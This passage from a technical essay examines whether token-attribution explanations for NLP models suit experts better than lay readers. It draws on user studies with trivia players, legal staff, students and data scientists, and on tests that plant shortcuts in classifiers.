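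Problems unique to attribution are harder to find. Its scores are difficult to put into plain words, but Shapley values, which belong to perturbation, are hardly easier to explain. An integrated gradients score is an average slope along a line that starts from an artificial empty text, which would mean nothing to most readers. A leave-one-out score is easier to explain. For the toy model, it could be captioned "Without 'not', the probability of 'positive' would fall from 73 to 12 percent."

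Only attribution requires someone to reduce hundreds of slopes per token to one number and, for some methods, choose a baseline embedding. These choices can change which words look dark, and a lay reader has no way to notice. They may also partly explain why integrated gradients did so much better than gradient × input in Lu and colleagues' experiment. A developer can address this by choosing and testing the method carefully, but no method would stop readers from overrating long words on a heatmap or give them the reasons that participants in the fake-review study missed.

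## Is attribution a tool for experts?

Luo and colleagues call attribution "more like a diagnosis method for deep learning experts", in contrast to the other three families. Their argument takes up one paragraph and cites no study of how people read explanations. It has four premises:

- Attribution gives each token its own score and does not join the highlighted tokens into phrases.
- People without machine-learning knowledge need coherent phrases to understand an explanation easily.
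- Research on the other three families pays more attention to faithfulness and readability.
- Experts can use scattered scores to find out how a model works and where it goes wrong.

The conclusion that attribution is a tool for experts is a criticism, because the survey is about methods meant to support ordinary users. According to the survey, non-experts would find the words that attribution highlights about as plausible as those highlighted by the other families of methods, but harder to understand.

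They also describe attribution as a preliminary approach that mostly came before the others matured, which is only partly true. Relevance propagation dates from 2015, but integrated gradients appeared in 2017, a year after LIME and the rationale system of Lei and co-authors.

### Scattered words in three of the four families

The contrast between attribution and the rest is much weaker in the survey's own account of each family:

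| Family | Phrases, according to Luo and colleagues | Faithfulness, according to Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted rationales | Training favors short, unbroken phrases | A main aim |
| Input perturbation | Mostly single words, except in Anchors | In doubt for LIME when the altered texts differ a lot from the original |
| Attention weights | Often scattered words | Disputed |
| Attribution | No phrases | Hardly considered |

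Only extracted rationales clearly do better than attribution on phrases, and the verdict on attribution's faithfulness doesn't account for the axioms of integrated gradients. The premises therefore support a contrast between extracted rationales on one side and attribution, attention and most perturbation methods on the other.

It is also doubtful that lay readers always need phrases. In the experiment by Lu and co-authors, crowdworkers could label most film reviews from five scattered words. The words clearly meant something to them, although guessing a label takes less understanding than explaining why a model chose it.

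### Grouping tokens into phrases

Software can also combine scattered attribution scores by adding up those of neighboring tokens. This is safer with integrated gradients, whose scores add up to a real change in the output, than with gradient × input, which would count the bonus for "not bad" twice.

Another option is to choose the phrases before computing the scores. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users divide a prompt into words, phrases or sentences. The tool removes random sets of these pieces, asks the language model for ten replies to each altered prompt, and counts how many meet a condition, such as containing "no". It then estimates a Shapley value for each piece. This method is perturbation, but developers could use the same phrases to group attribution scores.

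In an example from Boyle et al., GPT-4o mini advises against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare, because the customer dislikes raw meat. Scores for whole sentences pointed to the right two. The user wanted to know whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the only dish, so they split off phrases such as "signature and only dish" and ran the tool again. The new phrases received high scores, and a measure based on deletion and insertion curves rose from 0.77 to 0.96. A user could also keep regrouping the text until the explanation matches what they already believe, and Boyle et al. display the curves partly to guard against this.

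Ten people tried the tool, six of whom had experience with machine learning. They rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Four novices | Six people with machine-learning experience |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is easy to use | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| The tool is easy to learn | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| The tool helps in understanding the language model | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| I would like to use it frequently | 3.3 | 4.0 |

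The novices had trouble with the concepts behind the tool but found the result at least as helpful. There were only four novices, so one person's answer could move an average by more than a point.

Four other people with machine-learning training then compared these explanations with two automatic ones. They preferred the version with human-chosen phrases in 64 percent of cases, and the two automatic versions in 28 and 8 percent. Boyle and colleagues did not include novices in this comparison, so it cannot show that phrases matter more to lay readers. It suggests that experts like well-chosen phrases too, which casts some doubt on the idea that scattered tokens are good enough for them.

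A study of programmers had similar results. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduce FeatureSHAP, which computes Shapley values for whole requirements in a prompt or whole pieces of code. They showed six examples to 37 people, of whom about 70 percent were doctoral or master's students and 19 percent worked in industry. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. One participant said the highlights would help them write a better prompt, while another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements and neglected the others.

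The faithfulness rating is misnamed because it measures plausibility. Participants said whether they agreed that the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important, but they could not see what the model had used. The survey also had no comparison group with token-level scores or random highlights, so it is unclear how much of the approval was due to the grouping.

### Knowing the model and knowing the subject

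Luo and co-authors use "expert" to mean an expert in deep learning, so a lawyer who checks a model's reading of a contract counts as a non-expert. But the lawyer and a machine-learning engineer lack different knowledge. The engineer knows that integrated gradients depend on a baseline but may not know which clause decides a dispute. The lawyer can see at once that the model marked the wrong clause, but can't tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

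Knowledge of the subject can matter even among people who know equally much about the model. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) asked 96 English speakers to judge a neural network's readings of handwritten digits, some in familiar Arabic numerals and others in the script of Kannada, an Indian language. Each reading came with three similar training images as an explanation. With the unfamiliar digits, participants took longer, had more trouble telling right readings from wrong ones, and judged the explanations' helpfulness differently. The same people saw both kinds of digits, so differences in general ability cannot explain the result. However, the study used images explained by similar examples, and people may respond differently to marked text.

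### Trivia players with a computer teammate

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, tested highlights on expert players of Quizbowl, a trivia game that reveals each question word by word, with the hardest clues first. A player can interrupt at any time, earning ten points for a correct answer and losing five for a wrong one. Each player had a computer teammate that updated its suggestions every four words. The screen showed a random combination of three aids: a list of the computer's guesses with scores, highlighted words in the question, and short passages from the documents behind its top guess.

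The analysis covered 30 experts from a Quizbowl forum and 30 novices from a crowdworking site. The experts answered 1,983 questions and the novices 600. A regression separated the effect of each aid from the player's skill and the question's difficulty. Highlights improved accuracy the most for experts, while evidence improved it the most for novices. Experts benefited further from seeing both together, but novices did not.

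This may be because the two groups needed different things from the computer. An expert who half-remembers an answer may only need to see that the computer has picked up the right keywords, while a novice who has never heard of the answer needs the facts. Evidence could also help experts. On a question about Thoreau's *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw the evidence answered correctly before the halfway point, while the earliest correct answer without it came 72 percent of the way through.

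Without aids, the novices waited much longer than the experts before answering. With aids, they answered about as early as the experts but less accurately. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much, whereas experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions. Experts could also be too suspicious. Three rejected the correct guess "Copernicus", perhaps because the evidence contained a confusing "not".

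Only the experts faced opponents, which put them under pressure to answer quickly. Highlights help with this because players can keep their eyes on the question, so novices under the same pressure might have relied on them more. The computer was also a linear retrieval system that matched words in the question with words in documents, so the highlights were a fairly direct record of the match. Gradients are a much less direct record of how a neural network reached its answer.

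Even so, the experiment counts against dividing readers only by their knowledge of deep learning. Scattered keywords were most useful to people who knew a lot of trivia, and the study did not require them to know how the computer worked.

### Contracts and gradient highlights

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) tested highlights from an attribution method, gradient × input, with participants who worked in legal functions. They had seven minutes per statement to decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supported it, contradicted it or did not mention it. The highlights explained the answers of Flan-T5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to read such agreements. Participants first decided with access to the model's answer and its confidence, then saw the most important 5, 10 or 20 percent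 of words highlighted and decided again.

Each version of the study had 35 to 40 participants, who judged up to six statements each. These are the results for three versions, all with feedback after the final decision:

| Aids | Model's lead over the participants (F1 points) | Participants right when the model was right | Participants right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer and confidence | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% |
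| The same, then highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| The same, then influential training examples | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% |

With highlights, people agreed with the model slightly more often when it was right and corrected it less often when it was wrong. The second effect is uncertain because the model mislabelled only 11.3 percent of the test statements, so the last column is probably based on few cases. Another version, with neither highlights nor feedback, had a similarly low correction rate of 14.3 percent. Highlights did not reliably help people decide when to trust the model. The model alone did better than the participants in every version.

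In a smaller follow-up, the researchers gave 23 participants highlights for statements that the model had mislabelled, and warned them that its answers were probably wrong. The highlights still often helped them find the relevant passage. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues infer that the model had found the right evidence but mislabelled the statement anyway. Highlights would then have a more specific use, which is to show a developer that the model's reasoning needs work rather than its search. But highlighting every word that the agreement shares with the statement might have helped participants just as much, and that requires no model. The researchers mention this comparison but did not run it.

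Subject knowledge also exposed faults in the data. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of the participants' answers and changed the official label in the 11 cases where the participant's reasoning was convincing. These corrections raised the participants' F1 score on the 29 answers from 34.9 to 79.4 percent. Some of the model's apparent mistakes were therefore labelling errors, which an engineer without legal knowledge could easily have missed.

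The team also tested whether other language models could use the highlights to spot Flan-T5's errors. GPT-4o found 17.5 percent of the errors without highlights and 15 percent with them. A fine-tuned Llama 2 model found 10 percent without highlights and 5 percent with them. There were only about 40 errors, so the differences amount to one or two cases. The results give no sign that the highlights reveal when Flan-T5 is wrong.

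### Students who predicted a model's output

If technical knowledge makes scattered scores useful, people with some training should predict a model's outputs better after seeing the scores. Hase and Bansal tested this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks, one that classified sentences from film reviews by sentiment and one that estimated income from a table of personal data.

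The design avoided several weaknesses of earlier simulatability studies. Students did both forward and counterfactual simulation, first without explanations and then with them. In the forward test, they saw explanations only for other examples. The researchers balanced the cases so that students could not succeed by simply giving the correct label. These are the changes in accuracy over both tests, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals:

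| Method | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 (−8.6 to 10.6) | 11.25 (2.4 to 20.1) |
| Anchors | 1.71 (−7.7 to 11.1) | 5.01 (−3.6 to 13.6) |

LIME clearly helped students with tabular data but not with text, where their accuracy started at about 63 percent. The intervals for text are wide enough to include a benefit of ten points, so the study does not prove that these methods are useless for text.

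In one of its examples, the network judged a sentence about a "bittersweet" film to be positive. Replacing three words, including "bittersweet", changed the output to negative. LIME had given all of its selected words weights below 0.04, so participants had no reason to expect that changing them would matter. The Anchors rule contained only "bittersweet", so it no longer applied once that word was gone. Only 7 of the 13 answers participants gave after seeing explanations were correct.

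The students' ratings did not reliably predict how much an explanation helped. LIME received the highest average rating of the text methods, 4.78 out of 7. For text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Hase and Bansal caution that this result does not rule out a relationship, but it is still a reason not to give much weight to the favorable ratings for CafGa and FeatureSHAP.

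People who have taken one statistics course are not machine-learning experts, and LIME and Anchors are perturbation methods. The closest evidence on attribution is the hotel-review experiment by Arora and co-authors. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) identifies the two explanations that did not help people lower BERT's confidence as LIME and integrated gradients. Those participants were crowdworkers, so the result does not show whether experts would have done better.

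### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Professionals can misuse explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Some had charts of SHAP values, and others had charts from a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as happens when software fills in missing values with the average.

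This produced an obvious spike at age 38, but only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant decided that the spike made sense, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the 6 problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

In a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, the researchers gave about half the participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but their confidence in the explanations was not significantly lower. People in every group tended to think the model was ready for use. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to accept nonsensical explanations,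 which gives some support to the survey's claim about experts.

Unlike that study, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included a group without explanations in its experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. People with ready-made charts spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and their answers about the data and the model were 17 percent less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers think the charts encouraged people to settle for the first good-enough answer.

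Members of the comparison group could write code to produce their own explanations, with hints on how to do so, and some used an existing explanation package. But they had to decide what to examine and do the work themselves. The experiment therefore suggests that ready-made explanations discourage checking, even among people who know how to check, but it does not show that explanations themselves make experts worse.

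Some researchers in business schools make a different mistake. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5 percent treated the scores as evidence about the world. One paper used SHAP values to identify what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. But SHAP values describe what a model used to make its predictions. If guests who mention the pool also tend to mention friendly staff, a model could use either clue and predict equally well, so its SHAP values may not show which one satisfied the guests.

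Wang and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data, where the true effects were known. The explanations were often right on average but sometimes badly wrong, even when the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of these errors. One practical check is to train several equally accurate models and see whether their explanations agree. Wang and colleagues recommend using the scores to propose hypotheses and using other methods to confirm them.

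Nearly all this evidence about professionals comes from models of tabular data. Text models are unlikely to be easier to diagnose, because the meaning of a word such as "not" depends on the words around it, while a column such as age means the same thing in every row.

### Successes at diagnosis and planted shortcuts

Experts have nevertheless sometimes learned something important from marked words. Mudrakarta and co-authors, cited by Luo and colleagues, applied integrated gradients to a question-answering model and found that only a few words of each question contributed to the answer, so the model might give the same answer to a different question. Integrated gradients also led to the suspicion about the name "charles", and LIME revealed the classifier's reliance on message headers.

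Such cases show that marked words can lead to real faults, but not how often the methods miss a fault, because shortcuts that stay hidden go unreported. Researchers can measure the misses by planting shortcuts themselves. Bastings and colleagues did this in 2022 with BERT and recurrent classifiers, using shortcuts such as a single added word or two words in a certain order. Some of the most popular versions of the methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues advise repeating the test for each new task and model, because results may not carry over.

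Vitale and colleagues tested for the reverse error, which is giving credit to text that has no influence. They inserted an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras in caves, into a prompt and kept only the cases in which the language model's output did not change at all. FeatureSHAP gave the inserted sentence an average score of 0.01 to 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for random scores. The sentence scored zero in at least half of the cases.

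This test is easier than it looks because the researchers discarded every case in which adding the inserted sentence changed the output. A Shapley value averages a piece's contribution over all the orders in which the pieces can be added. In a prompt with five pieces, the inserted sentence comes last in a fifth of those orders, and there its contribution is always zero because of how the cases were selected.

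They also ran a harder version with sentences from other prompts, and compared FeatureSHAP with GPT-5-mini, which guessed the scores from the prompt and output. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons, but the average scores were similar. A reader who sees only the prompt and output can therefore do fairly well, since irrelevant sentences tend to look irrelevant. A hidden shortcut is harder to spot this way, because a model may rely on a word that no sensible reader would suspect.

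### A stronger argument for the same conclusion

The evidence gives little support to the idea that experts read scattered scores well and lay readers do not. There is a better argument for linking attribution with experts, which depends on what people can do after they have seen the scores:

1. An attribution score is a clue about which tokens to test. It does not establish what the model would do if they changed.
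2. Testing the clue requires running the model on edited texts.
3. Testing the attribution method requires more, such as randomizing the model's weights, trying several baselines or planting a shortcut in the training data.
4. Machine-learning experts with access to the model can do all of this, while lay readers and most domain experts cannot.

In the toy model, a lay reader who sees only the gradient × input scores for "not bad" will probably conclude that both words are positive. An expert can run the model on all four combinations of the two words and find that neither is positive on its own. A 200-token review has too many combinations to test, but if attribution narrows the search to five words, 32 runs cover them all.

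Attribution's speed also helps with diagnosis, because a developer usually wants to find faults that recur across many texts. For 10,000 reviews of 200 tokens each, gradient × input takes 10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes. Leave-one-out would take about 2 million forward passes, and LIME with its default settings would take 50 million. The developer could then list the words that score high in many reviews and test the surprising ones.

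This argument also applies to attention and LIME. Attention weights take even less computation, and anyone who can query a model can follow up a clue from LIME. Attribution differs in that computing the scores and checking the method both require access to the weights, so its natural users are people who already work on the model.

A follow-up test also cannot recover a clue that attribution missed. If the shortcut is not among the five highest-scoring words, none of the 32 runs will reveal it, and the developer may gain false confidence. A lay reader might lose little if a heatmap omits one of several good reasons, but missing a shortcut defeats the purpose of an audit. Tests with planted shortcuts are therefore especially important for the diagnostic use.

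The strongest objection to calling attribution a tool for experts comes from the two studies of data scientists, who had the skills to investigate but often didn't. Even people who can test a clue may not do so if a neat chart persuades them that they have already found the answer. A development team could respond by not treating a highlighted word as a cause until someone has edited it and recorded the new output.

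Domain experts would help with such a procedure because they know which edits preserve a text's meaning. In the contract task, a lawyer with no knowledge of gradients could rewrite a clause in equivalent terms, and an engineer could then check whether the model's answer stays the same without having to understand the contract.

None of these studies tested whether attribution scores help machine-learning experts find more faults in a text model. To test this fairly, researchers could plant several shortcuts in a classifier and give every expert the same time and the same freedom to run it. One group would see attribution scores, another random scores, and a third no scores. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the attribution scores help, and comparing both with the third would show whether seeing any heatmap makes experts test the model less.
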